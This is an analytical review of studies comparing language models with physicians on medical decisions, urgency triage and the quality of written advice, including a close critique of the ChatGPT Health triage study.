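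Seven questions described a patient and asked whether a biopsy was required, with answers from "definitely yes" to "definitely not". Four more asked for safety limits, such as the highest acceptable blood pressure. Each answer scored 0 to 4 points, for a maximum of 44, and a higher total meant more willingness to do a biopsy. The researchers compared each model's answer to each question with the physicians' most common answer.

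| | Total score, of 44 | Matches with physicians' most common answer, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' most common answers | 23 | – |
| MedLM | 11 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 22–24 | 6 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 23 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 23 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 29 | 4 |
| Claude 3 | 34 | 4 |

The eighth model, from Mistral, gave no answer to the seven patient questions and matched the physicians on none of the others.

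MedLM's total was about as low as those of the most cautious 1% of clinicians, and Claude 3's was higher than those of 99% of clinicians. One question described a patient with blood and protein in the urine, very poor kidney function and kidneys that looked normal on a scan. MedLM's answer was "probably not" and Claude 3's was "definitely yes", which was also the physicians' most common answer.

Copilot and ChatGPT-3.5 each had a total of 20 points, the same as the physicians' most common answers, but Copilot matched those answers on only two questions. It answered "probably yes" for six of the seven patients and "unsure" for the other, while the physicians' most common answers ranged from "definitely yes" to "probably not". Copilot was about as willing to do a biopsy as the physicians overall, but it barely distinguished between patients who needed one and patients who didn't, which the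 total scores alone would not show.

ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each matched the physicians' most common answer on six of the 11 questions, roughly as often as the average kidney doctor in the study, who would match it about 5.6 times. That average is the sum of the shares of physicians who chose the most common answer to each question. The shares ranged from 31.6%, for the lowest acceptable haemoglobin level, to 66.5%, for the lowest acceptable platelet count. GPT-4 had an advantage because it gave two answers to each of two questions, and the researchers counted a match if either was the most common one. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers put the questions to each only once, so current models could give quite different totals.

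### Following guidelines and agreeing with physicians

Guidelines give researchers a fixed standard, but an answer that follows them may still differ from a physician's. Liévin and colleagues note that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do. In their experiment, specialists judged that AMIE's treatments followed the guidelines in 97% of scenarios after the third visit, compared with 79% for the physicians. The guidelines were British and the physicians worked in Canada and India, so some of the difference may be because they were used to different local practices, although they could look the guidelines up.

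In *Performance of large language models in urological decision support*, Tunçekin and Aktaş (2026) compared models' answers only with guidelines. They wrote 105 questions based on European recommendations for kidney and urinary stones and put them to GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo, Claude and Gemini. Two urologists scored each answer 2 if it fully followed the guideline, 1 if it partly did and 0 if it didn't, and settled differences by discussion.

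The models averaged between 1.81 and 1.87 out of 2. No answer got a 0, so the models followed the guideline fully in 81% to 87% of their answers and partly in the rest. The abstract gives different averages and names a different model as the lowest scorer, but the paper found no significant difference between the models.

Before their discussion, the two urologists agreed with a kappa of only 0.28 to 0.32. Most answers got the same score, which tends to lower kappa, but the urologists still often disagreed about which answers fell short. Even with a written guideline, someone has to judge whether a free-text answer complies with it. The questions were also easier than many real decisions because the researchers derived them from the guideline's recommendations, so the guideline answered every one.

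Guidelines can also recommend more than a doctor has time to do. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) used a 2017 survey in which 137 US primary care physicians planned preventive care for two invented patients. Both patients smoked and had obesity, high blood pressure and high cholesterol. The physicians rated how likely they were to discuss each of 12 or 13 services, such as cancer screening and help with diet, in a 40-minute visit and in a visit with only five minutes for prevention. A national task force recommends all of these services, so physicians can't use its recommendations to decide which to leave out.

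Seven models answered the same survey, each playing 137 physicians with different ages, experience and types of practice. Their rankings were close to the physicians', with an average correlation of 0.83, where 1 means the same order. The models matched the physicians' pattern 94% of the time for services that at least three-quarters or at most a quarter of physicians would discuss, but only 21% of the time for services on which physicians were more divided.

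Physicians had no clear majority view on many of these services, so the 21% doesn't mean that the models contradicted most physicians. On those services, a model apparently counted as a match only if the physicians it was playing were divided too, but each model tended to give much the same answer whichever physician it played. A patient who consulted several physicians would hear a range of views that one model doesn't reproduce.

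The models also differed from physicians in a consistent direction. Physicians were divided on some lifestyle services, such as advice on diet and exercise. In short visits, 38% of physicians would probably or definitely discuss these services, compared with 8.8% of the physicians the models played. Earlier research on the same survey had concluded that physicians gave this advice too low a priority, given how much it could extend life. The models exaggerated what was probably a mistake, so matching physicians perfectly would not have been a good result here.

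Some models did better than physicians on another measure, the average number of years of life added per chosen service. Four of the seven models beat the physicians in three of the four scenarios, and one did in the fourth. But dropping the least useful service raises this average, so it favors short lists, whereas the rubric for the management cases favored long ones. The models and physicians who chose fewer services generally scored higher, even though a longer list could add more years in total.

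### Do physicians weigh treatment options better?

In *Dr. ChatGPT is Getting Remarkably Good at Diagnosing Health Problems* (2026), Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia, distinguishes diagnosis from management. He sees diagnosis as largely a matter of recognising patterns, which models do well, while management means choosing among several reasonable options for a particular person. News sites reprinted the essay in August as The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026).

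The essay gives the example of two 68-year-old men, Marcus and Tomás, who have the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Each can have surgery or radiation now, which risks incontinence and sexual problems, or have regular tests and start treatment only if the tumour grows. In a 15-year study of such men, fewer than 3 in 100 died of the cancer whether they were treated immediately or monitored, though it spread about twice as often in those who were monitored. Marcus is otherwise healthy and can't bear to leave a cancer untreated, so he chooses treatment. The doctor recommends monitoring for Tomás, who has advanced heart failure, which threatens him more than the tumour does, and who has seen radiation leave a friend diminished.

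This example shows why the two men need different plans, but not that a model would choose worse if it knew the same things about them. The doctor's advantage in the example is having known the patient for years. This may help, but the studies described here hardly test it, because their physicians worked from written cases or met an actor for the first time. It also requires a long-term doctor, and many people see a different clinician at each visit. A patient can also tell a model about a heart condition or a friend's experience with radiation.

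When physicians and models had the same information, the results don't support the claim that physicians weigh the options better. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, who include Parsons, GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7% and physicians without it averaged 35.7%, but the difference could have been due to chance. Physicians with GPT-4's help scored higher than those without it on questions that depended on the details of the case (42.4% compared with 34.9%), although the checklist problem applies to these scores too. The AMIE results are stronger evidence against the claim because the specialists could mark a plan down for inappropriate treatment.

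The shoulder and biopsy studies also weaken the claim that physicians differ only because they fit each plan to the patient. The six shoulder surgeons had identical descriptions of each patient but were unanimous on only six of 40. Toal and colleagues report that willingness to do a biopsy varied with the physician's age, sex, seniority and country. Some of the variation in treatment therefore comes from differences between doctors. Models have the same fault, since their advice varied with the product and, in the shoulder study, from one session to the next.

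In October, Parsons made a different argument in a piece written with Adam Rodman of Harvard, a senior researcher on Brodeur and colleagues' paper who also worked on the AMIE study. They wrote that "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine", and that someone must answer for doing so, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). On this view, the physician's lasting role is to take responsibility for the decision, however accurate models become.

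A higher model score can't refute that argument, because the argument is about who should be responsible. But Parsons and Rodman also make a testable claim, that clinicians weigh options differently when they know they will have to answer for the result. The physicians in these studies weren't responsible for real patients, so their choices can't show whether that responsibility leads to better decisions.

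## Agreement on how urgently to seek care

People with a new symptom often have to decide how soon and where to get help before anyone knows what is wrong. This decision is called triage. Published error rates for models depend heavily on which cases count as emergencies and on whether the model has to answer with a single letter, even though the answers fall on a short scale.

### Triage scales and two kinds of error

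A typical scale for advice to the public has four levels: monitor the problem at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Hospitals use other scales to sort patients on arrival. Many American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1, for patients who need life-saving treatment immediately, to 5. It is based on both urgency and the tests and treatments a patient is likely to need.

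Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the reference answer, and over-triage means advising more. A person having a heart attack may die if advised to wait until Monday. Over-triage can send someone with heartburn to the emergency department, where they lose an evening, may get a large bill and take up staff time that a sicker patient needs. Over-triage is a far less serious error than under-triage but can be far more common.

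Suppose 1,000 people ask about chest pain and 20 of them are having a heart attack. A cautious model sends 300 people to the emergency department, including 19 of the 20. A more relaxed model sends 100, including 15 of the 20. The relaxed model is right about 91% of people and the cautious one about only 72%, but the relaxed model misses five heart attacks and the cautious one misses one. Catching the additional four takes 196 more needless visits, or 49 for each heart attack. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse someone considers a missed heart attack than a needless visit, and accuracy counts both errors equally.

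Hospital staff also tend to err towards caution. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which 32.2% of patients got the wrong ESI level by the study's definition. Staff rated 3.3% of patients not urgent enough and nearly nine times as many too urgent.

A model can have a low overall rate of under-triage but a high rate among the sickest patients. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared the ESI levels a model assigned to 10,030 hospital cases with the recorded levels. The model matched the record in 57.5% of cases and under-triaged 13.1%. Among patients recorded as level 1, it under-triaged 67.1%. Nearly all of those got level 2, which still puts a patient near the front of the queue, so the likely harm is smaller than one would expect from the percentage alone. A second version, with added rules, gave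 the same level every time the researchers repeated a case, but it under-triaged more patients, 29.8% overall and 85.1% at level 1.

### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

The best-known test of a model's advice on urgency is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 960 answers from ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January 2026, starting two days after OpenAI launched it. They had written 30 scenarios in two versions each, for a total of 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and history, while the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results.

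Each vignette had 16 variants. The researchers changed whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the message identified the patient as Black, whether a relative or friend had played down the symptoms, and whether a barrier such as a lack of insurance made it hard to get care. They entered each variant in a new conversation.

Three physicians, all among the paper's authors, used published guidelines to choose the right level of urgency for each vignette. They first chose separately, with a kappa of 0.90, and then resolved their differences. Half the vignettes ended up with one correct level, and the other half with two neighbouring levels that the physicians considered equally acceptable.

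The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, write a short explanation, choose one of four letters, and state its confidence as a percentage. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. The table shows the results for the vignettes with one correct level.

| Correct level | Answers | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
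| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the announcement from the researchers' own institution, highlighted the 51.6% in the last row, reporting that the tool had under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care.

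The 52% under-triage rate comes from 33 of 64 answers, which cover only four vignettes and two conditions. One condition is an asthma attack in a 36-year-old who has wheezed for 12 hours and got only partial relief from four uses of an inhaler. The other is diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, in a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers (87.5%) and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32 (15.6%). Because the 52% averages two such different rates, a different second condition could have changed it considerably.

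The figure excludes many other serious conditions. For 12 scenarios, including suspected appendicitis, a blood clot in the leg and bleeding from the stomach, the physicians accepted either going to the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. ChatGPT Health gave an acceptable answer 99.5% of the time in these scenarios.

During peer review, a referee questioned the small number of emergencies. The researchers then tested four textbook ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers. Including these answers lowers the under-triage rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. This rate depends on the researchers' choice of emergencies as much as the original did, so neither is the true rate. The referee also pointed out that 960 answers make the test look larger than it was, because most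 of the variations barely changed the answers.

Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the errors were clear and dangerous even if the sample was small. They argued that ketoacidosis is by definition an emergency, however mild it looks. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. They concluded that it recognises emergencies with classic signs but fails when the danger comes from how the illness is likely to develop. The asthma answers fit this conclusion well, but two conditions are too few to establish a general pattern.

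The 65% over-triage rate for problems that could be managed at home also comes from only four scenarios. In one, a young adult has bright red bleeding from the rectum, which the reference answer says is fine to monitor at home. ChatGPT Health recommended more urgent care in 31 of 32 answers, which many people would probably call sensible. Across the four scenarios, over-triage was 95.3% without test results and 34.4% with them.

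### Reassuring relatives and crisis alerts

For vignettes with two acceptable levels of urgency, the researchers counted how often ChatGPT Health's answer differed from its answer to the plain version. It differed 13.3% of the time when the vignette included a reassuring remark from a relative or friend, and 3.3% of the time when it didn't. The remark was the only one of the four variations with a statistically significant effect.

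The evidence does not strongly support eWeek's claim, in *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, that the remark made the tool much more likely to suggest less urgent care. Of the 40 answers that changed, with or without a remark, 21 became less urgent and 19 more urgent. Most of the changes were between two levels that the physicians had accepted, and only 3 of 480 answers to these vignettes fell below the acceptable range. When the only correct level was an urgent one, under-triage was slightly lower with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

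The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, but there were too few errors to rule one out. Among the urgent cases, the odds of under-triage for Black patients could have been from half to more than seven times those for white patients.

ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner linking to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline when a user may be at risk. Across 14 vignettes covering seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in only 41 of 224 answers, and it never appeared for 10 of the vignettes. For one patient who had described a method, it appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained no test results and in none when the message included normal blood results, which have no bearing on whether such a patient needs a crisis line.

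The banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers to patients with active suicidal thoughts who had described a method, and in 23 of 96 answers to those who had not. In each group, all the banners came from a single scenario. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's announcement, but these counts don't clearly support that. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the referees that they had found no systematic relationship between the alerts and clinical severity. "Erratic" is a better description, and the problem is still serious because 80 of the 96 answers to people who had described a method lacked the banner.

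The banner is separate from the written reply, so a reply can address the danger even when the banner doesn't appear. In the main test, ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in only 1 of 64 answers to the psychiatric vignettes with one correct urgency level. But a faulty alert could affect many people. Medical Economics cites OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

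### The same cases in other formats

OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect normal use. According to eWeek, a spokesperson told CNBC that ChatGPT Health is meant for continuing conversations in which people can add context. The company also said it keeps updating the model, Pulse Today reported.

The referees had raised a similar problem, and one suggested letting ChatGPT Health answer in its own words. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the letter answers because they make scoring reproducible, but acknowledged that free-text answers might include more hedging. They also argued that error rates in real use were probably at least as high as theirs, because real users give less complete information than the vignettes did.

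In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format matters. They gave six models (two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) the variant of each of the 60 vignettes that had no reassuring remark and no obstacle to care. They did not retest ChatGPT Health because it was not available in Australia, where they work.

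They also had a model rewrite each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing any facts. A physician checked the rewrites and had eight replaced. The six models answered both wordings with a letter and, in separate runs, in free text. They answered each vignette once in free text with the original wording and twice in each of the other three combinations. Two automated graders converted the free text into letters. The table shows how often the models' answers fell within the range the original physicians had accepted.

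| | Answer by letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording | 84.4% | 78.7% |

The differences are small, and ChatGPT Health scored 80.0% on the same 60 variants. But the format made a large difference on the four emergency vignettes. The next table shows how many answers advised anything less urgent than going to the emergency department immediately. It gives both counts where the two graders disagreed.

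| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, original format | Six models, original format | Six models, patient's wording, free text | Six models, patient's wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4 or 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
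| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6 or 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The same six models therefore had an under-triage rate of 17%, 21% or 50%, depending on the format. When they answered the original wording in free text, the rate was 35%.

The free-text answers show why. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis and no test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scale has no level for "today", and the graders were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions, so they often recorded this advice as "within 24–48 hours". No free-text answer to an emergency vignette scored lower than that.

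About 60% of all free-text answers to the patient's wording made going to the emergency department depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. In ordinary use the patient could reply, but the test ended after one message.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The rerun of the 60 vignettes was the second of two experiments in the paper. In the first, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used 17 scenarios that models had written under a physician's direction. Five models were right 63.6% of the time in the exam-style format and 70.1% of the time when they answered patient-style messages in free text. Free text therefore seemed to improve accuracy in the first experiment and reduce it slightly in the second.

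The most striking result in the first experiment came from one asthma case, which the researchers ran 25 times per model in each format. When the models had to choose a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care, GPT-5.2 recommended it in 16% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 24%. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

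The first experiment's main comparison changed several things at once. The free-text version dropped the instructions as well as the letters, and some of its messages left out measurements. The cases were also different. The ketoacidosis patient, for example, was so obviously ill that every model recommended emergency care in every run. The second experiment kept the facts the same and varied the wording and the type of answer separately, so it better shows the effect of each.

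Converting free text into letters also affects the two experiments differently. In the first experiment's asthma case, the three models clearly recommended emergency care in their own words but chose a letter for less urgent care. In the second experiment, they often gave same-day advice with conditions, and it lost its urgency when a grader had to fit it to the scale. In an earlier version of the paper, which contained only the first experiment, the researchers blamed the format rather than the models' ability. They have since narrowed that claim.

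The models wrote a new answer for each format, so the experiments can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. A model that has to pick one letter may actually give more cautious advice than it would in conversation.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) studied three small models that anyone can download. A simple classifier was trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency. It separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in both formats when it used the activity recorded over the text of the case. The signal was weaker just before the model chose a letter. This suggests that the format affects the model's choice of answer much more than how it processes the case. The effect of format also varied by model. Free text raised accuracy by 17 points for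 the smallest model and lowered it by 10 for a larger one from the same family.

### What is left of the warning

The evidence doesn't support the claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. The claim is based on only two conditions, and other models' results on the same vignettes changed greatly with the format. The reference answer for the asthma case is also open to dispute. The physician who audited the rerun, and was one of its authors, didn't think the emergency department was the only defensible advice for someone who could still speak in full sentences. However, three physicians had agreed on the reference answer, and guidelines supported them.

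But the format can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT Health and six other models answered differently when given the same prompt and the same letters. When the asthma vignette included test results, ChatGPT Health advised waiting in 13 of 16 answers, while the other models sent the patient to the emergency department in all 12 of theirs. The most likely reason is that ChatGPT Health was running on a weaker model, which Ramaswamy and colleagues logged as a version of GPT-5 mini.

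The rerun's 17% may also be too favourable to the other models, because it covers only the plainest variant of each vignette. ChatGPT Health was wrong on only one of those four variants. In a smaller check, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 variants of the two symptoms-only vignettes on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to do so about as often as ChatGPT Health, in 16 of 32 answers compared with 15 of 32. Claude's failures were more common when a relative had played down the symptoms.

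The evidence is mixed on Ramaswamy and colleagues' argument that models would perform worse in real use. Patient-style wording did not reduce accuracy when the models answered by letter, but those messages kept every fact. Even in the original format, the six models were less accurate on vignettes without test results (76.9%) than on those with them (86.7%), and most people asking about a symptom at home have no test results.

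None of these studies repeated the crisis banner test, so that finding applies to the January version, and the product has changed since then. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant, the free default model, now performs about as well as its most advanced models on the company's own health tests. Those tests don't show whether the new version would tell the asthma patient to go to hospital.

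### Psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger set of emergencies and found a much lower rate of under-triage. It used 112 psychiatric vignettes, 28 at each of four urgency levels. The levels were much like those in the ChatGPT Health study, except that the second meant an assessment within a week. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes and a psychiatrist checked them. Each chatbot received all the relevant facts of a case in a single message.

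The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always by advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The 95% confidence interval, 1.8% to 15.9%, is wide because the same 28 emergencies recur across the chatbots. In the missed cases, the chatbots' answers often noted that the person was deteriorating badly but treated the absence of a familiar warning sign, such as active suicidal intent, as reassuring. The ChatGPT Health answers about asthma had shown similar reasoning.

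Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. The chatbots did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, getting 19.6% right, and four chatbots got none right. ChatGPT Health had shown the opposite pattern, doing best at the middle levels of urgency.

Clinicians also found the middle levels hard. Fifty of them rated the vignettes, with five to eight ratings for each, and two clinicians rating the same vignette agreed only 63% of the time (kappa 0.50). The chatbots under-triaged 8.1% of the vignettes that at least three-quarters of the clinicians had rated as emergencies. Some of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a competing health chatbot and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

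The chatbots ranked the cases similarly by urgency but used different cutoffs between levels. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. Weilnhammer and colleagues developed a correction for each chatbot, such as moving some of its answers down a level, and applied it to reworded messages about the same cases. Accuracy improved without any more missed emergencies. The correction might not work as well on new cases, but the improvement suggests that much of the error comes from how cautious each chatbot is, which developers can adjust.

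The format mattered less here than in the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. When the chatbots gave a one-sentence recommendation in their own words, they recognised 96.2% of emergencies, compared with 94.4% when they chose a level. The request asked them to say when any assessment should happen, which probably made their answers easier to convert to a level.

The chatbots' stated confidence was almost no help in spotting mistakes. The psychiatric chatbots rated their confidence "high" in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, and that small gap may exist because some vignettes were easier than others. Within the same vignette, higher confidence didn't predict a better answer.

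### Triage by conversation

The tests described so far gave the model a single message. A triage nurse usually starts with a brief complaint and a few measurements, then asks questions. To test models in this kind of exchange, Zhu and colleagues simulated conversations from 4,041 emergency department records. One model played the clinician and could see the patient's age, vital signs and some earlier records. Another played the patient and could reveal only facts from the record, such as symptoms and medicines. A program traced each fact to its source.

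When 11 models questioned the same simulated patient, they had all drawn out about 19% of the available facts after two questions and about 53% after six. After ten questions, the totals ranged from 58% to 68%. GPT-5.6 reached 66% and Claude Fable 5 reached 64%, while MedGemma, a much smaller medical model, reached 68%. Some of the models with the highest totals asked more open questions, which let the patient mention things the model had not asked about.

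The extra facts made the recorded ESI level easier to predict. Zhu and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict it from the facts gathered so far in a conversation. After ten rounds of their original set of conversations, the model was right 59% of the time, compared with 42% for always naming the most common level. Its uncertainty fell from the equivalent of five equally likely levels to about three. This drop shows how much the conversation had narrowed the possibilities, but not whether the language models' stated confidence was any more reliable than in the psychiatric test.

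Asking good questions and judging the answers were separate skills. Several models drew out more facts than Claude Fable 5 in their own interviews, but Claude Fable 5 was best at predicting the recorded level when every model read the same finished conversations. These results support OpenAI's point that a single message is a poor test of a tool meant for conversation. But the simulated patients answered from the records of people who had already gone to an emergency department, not people at home still deciding whether to go.

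## How physicians rate the models' answers

Preference ratings measure how much physicians approve of an answer, not how closely it matches their own. Researchers show physicians several answers to a question and ask them to pick the best or rate each one, without asking how they would have answered it themselves. A physician may rate an answer highly even if it is quite different from what they would have written, because it is also reasonable, because it covers more, or because they missed an error in it.

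In a hypothetical case, a 34-year-old woman asks about headaches that begin with zigzag lines in her vision, and mentions that she takes the combined contraceptive pill. A physician replies, "That sounds like migraine with aura. See your doctor soon about changing your pill, because the two together raise your risk of stroke." A model writes 300 sympathetic words about sleep, triggers and painkillers but doesn't mention the pill. A rater who notices this omission will prefer the physician's reply, but a hurried rater who scores both for clarity, completeness and empathy may well prefer the model's.

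### Forum replies and Med-PaLM 2

The best-known early study is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). In December 2022, the researchers gave ChatGPT 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer the public. Health professionals then compared ChatGPT's reply to each question with the physician's, without being told who had written which. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They also rated 45.1% of its replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

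ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. The physicians were volunteers answering strangers in their spare time, and they had little reason to write at length or add a kind word. Ayers and colleagues found that longer physician replies got better ratings, but still lower ones than ChatGPT's. Length therefore probably explains only part of the gap in ratings.

Tone is harder to adjust for. Preference tests measure something close to what models were rewarded for in training, so a warm, orderly style may raise a model's rating even if the medical content is no better.

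In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) had physicians compare answers from Med-PaLM 2, a Google model adapted for medicine, with answers that physicians had written for the study. The answers covered 1,066 health questions of the kind the public asks. The raters preferred the model's answers on eight of nine measures, including how well they reflected medical consensus and how unlikely they were to cause harm. The exception was the measure of inaccurate or irrelevant information. The model's answers were much longer than the physicians', which gave it more room to be complete but also to include something wrong or irrelevant.

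### Region and years in practice

In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, Blankson and colleagues (2026) used the same Reddit forum to test whether preferences vary with where physicians work and how long they have practised. Between March and May 2025, 52 physicians each ranked three replies to each of three questions. The replies came from GPT-4, Meta AI and a verified physician on the forum.

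GPT-4 had the best average rank, at 1.63, followed by Meta AI at 1.83 and the physicians at 2.53. GPT-4's reply beat the physician's in 118 of 150 comparisons, or 78%, almost exactly the rate that Ayers and colleagues found. The physicians' replies came from the same forum as in that study, so this result has the same weakness. It confirms that physicians prefer a model's reply to a forum reply, but it doesn't show how the model would compare with a physician who was trying to write a full answer.

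The regional groups are too small for the comparison to be of much use. GPT-4's average rank was 1.55 among 25 physicians in North America, 1.59 among 13 in Africa and 1.91 among eight in Asia, and chance could easily produce differences of that size. The paper also reports that Meta AI narrowly led in Europe and in "the Americas", a category separate from North America, but each of those regions had one respondent. Meta AI's average rank in the Americas is 1.75 in the abstract and 1.67 in the text, but one person ranking three sets of replies cannot produce an average of 1.75.

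Experience made no clear difference either. Physicians with under five years in practice gave GPT-4 an average rank of 1.58. The nine with more than 15 years gave the models' replies 1.75 and the physicians' replies 2.62. Blankson and colleagues ran no statistical tests on these groups because they were so small, but every group ranked the physicians' replies last.

### Doctors and models in Kenya

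A larger study, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), gave physicians more time and a more realistic task. It began with 7,606 scenarios that 145 Kenyan nurses had written from their own work. Fifty-one doctors wrote advice for the nurse in each suitable case, and the researchers drew a random sample of 507 cases across 12 areas of care, from childbirth to mental health. Five models (GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma) answered the same cases in mid-2025.

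Six Kenyan family physicians, each with 10 to 16 years of experience, worked in pairs to rate the answers without knowing who had written them. They scored 11 qualities from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). When two raters differed by one point, the researchers kept the lower score. The table gives average scores for eight of the qualities.

| Quality | Doctors | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
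| Shows accurate, expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Follows guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Understands and addresses the question | 2.99 | 4.32–4.74 |
| Any harm would be minor | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Harm is unlikely | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Contains nothing unnecessary | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| Shows no demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

The models scored higher than the doctors on nine of the 11 qualities and about the same on the last two in the table. The doctors came closer on whether advice suited local conditions, scoring 4.33 to o3's 4.86. That is notable for a model trained mostly on text from richer countries, although each model had been prompted to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to use local guidelines.

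More than half of the doctors who answered the cases had less than a year's professional experience. Mwaniki and colleagues chose them because such doctors often supervise nurses in Kenyan public clinics. The comparison is therefore relevant to those clinics, but it doesn't include experienced physicians, who served only as raters.

The doctors also worked under conditions that favoured short answers. They wrote by hand, typically for 10 to 15 minutes per case, and produced 5,107 usable answers, about 100 per doctor. The researchers had told them to suggest tests and treatment but had not shown them the scoring criteria. The widest gap in the table is for leaving out something critical, the criterion on which tiredness would lower a doctor's score most. The low score for understanding the question is harder to explain, because these doctors had trained for the task and the questions came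 from local nurses. Raters who thought an answer lacked detail may have marked it down on every criterion, including those that have little to do with length.

Other choices favoured the doctors. The researchers removed 231 of the doctors' answers as incomplete or poor before the analysis, and the doctors had first excluded cases that they considered unsuitable. The gaps in the harm scores are also hard to explain by style alone, because an answer that omits a necessary referral can injure a patient even if its writer had little time. However, the scores are still opinions about written cases, and nobody followed a patient to see whether the advice would have worked.

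Each doctor's answer cost $3.35 in paid time, while each model's answer cost between $0.008 and $0.017. These figures exclude the cost of checking the answers and running a service to provide them.

### OpenAI's own evaluations

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) describes an evaluation in which physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and access to the internet but not to AI. A second panel of physicians compared these replies with those of several models. The panel reviewed 3,500 responses for accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and how much they would help someone make a health decision.

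The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on all five criteria. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* gives the model's highest score as 89.9%. The panel also found that, less often than the physicians, the model missed warning signs or a need for referral, ignored local healthcare conditions, or failed to ask for information it needed. Because these faults are specific, they are better evidence of a medical difference between the answers than a general preference would be.

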